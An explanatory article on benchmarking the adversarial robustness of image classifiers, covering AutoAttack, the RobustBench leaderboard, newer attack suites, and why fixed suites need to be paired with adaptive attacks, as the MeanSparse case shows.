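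In 2020, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 models without random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a test using 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each.

AutoAttack also lowered the reported robust accuracy of all nine randomised models, seven of them by more than 10 points, but Croce and Hein had to modify it. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because the images it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can restore the correct label.

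### RobustBench and newer test suites

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) used AutoAttack as the standard test for a public leaderboard, which grew to more than 120 models. Its leading CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ is a large network from 2024, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2020 AutoAttack paper was 59.53% at the same budget.

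Better training methods account for only part of this progress. The leading model was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that RobustBench entries differ in architecture, training budget and synthetic data, so their ranks do not isolate the effect of the training method.

The ranks also depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places.

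Several newer suites are faster or stronger than AutoAttack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss equal to the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct class's probability. The paper's PMA+ suite combines an attack on this loss with targeted Auto-PGD. It beat AutoAttack on all 29 leaderboard models tested and took a quarter of the time, but its margin was only 0.02 to 0.15 points.

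Xie and colleagues also combined 17 attacks to see how much AutoAttack misses. On nine of ten leading CIFAR-10 models, the combination lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.18 points more than AutoAttack did, and on the tenth by 0.99 points more. On most of these models, other existing attacks therefore find few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. This result may not hold for defences that mask gradients. PMA+ has no search-based attack, and its new loss would lose its gradient if a model multiplied its logits by 200, as cross-entropy does. Its targeted Auto-PGD runs would have to make up for both weaknesses.

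Scionis and colleagues built suites of minimum-norm attacks with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added queries where the gain in average optimality score per query was largest. The table compares the largest suite with AutoAttack at the usual budgets, on 13 models that were not used to choose the attacks.

| Norm | Models on which the suite matched or beat AutoAttack | Average reduction in robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
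|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

Under ℓ2, even the smallest suite matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models. AutoAttack made up to about 7,000 queries per image, but far fewer on weak models, because it stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly better at the usual budget. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their suites contain only white-box, gradient-based attacks and cannot faithfully test models with obfuscated gradients.

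Others save time by running a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests 2,500 images, a quarter of the full set. At that sample size, a robust accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, though comparisons between models on the same images are more precise. The paper argues that attacks usually succeed early if they succeed at all, but Liang and colleagues had found that even AutoAttack's full number of steps was often too few. Results from a reduced version also can't be compared directly with those on the leaderboard.

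### Fixed tests and adapted attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the developers then change the defence, it needs a new adaptive attack. A fixed suite of attacks cannot adapt to the defence, and developers may, even unintentionally, choose a design that defeats it.

MeanSparse, an operation that its developers add to a network after training, is a good example from RobustBench. They added it to the leading CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models in the table.

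| Dataset | Model | AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Without MeanSparse | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | With MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Without MeanSparse | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | With MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. But the model with MeanSparse did slightly worse than the one without it under Auto-PGD with BPDA on CIFAR-10 and under an adapted attack on CIFAR-100.

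The case for a fixed suite is that anyone can run and repeat the same test, whereas adapted attacks depend on the skill and effort of whoever designs them. Developers have little incentive to break their own defences, and guidelines have not solved this problem. Pintor and colleagues cite 13 defences that were published after detailed guidelines appeared and still had overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack.

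The two approaches work well together because any valid attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the most informative. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest known bound, and its maintainers invite people to submit better attacks and adaptive evaluations.

For a conventional adversarially trained network, AutoAttack is probably close to sufficient, since 17 more attacks added little. A defence that has a new component, a detector or random behaviour also needs to be tested with an attack adapted to it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single procedure yet handles gradient masking in both deterministic and randomised models, let alone in systems that combine images with text or act as agents.
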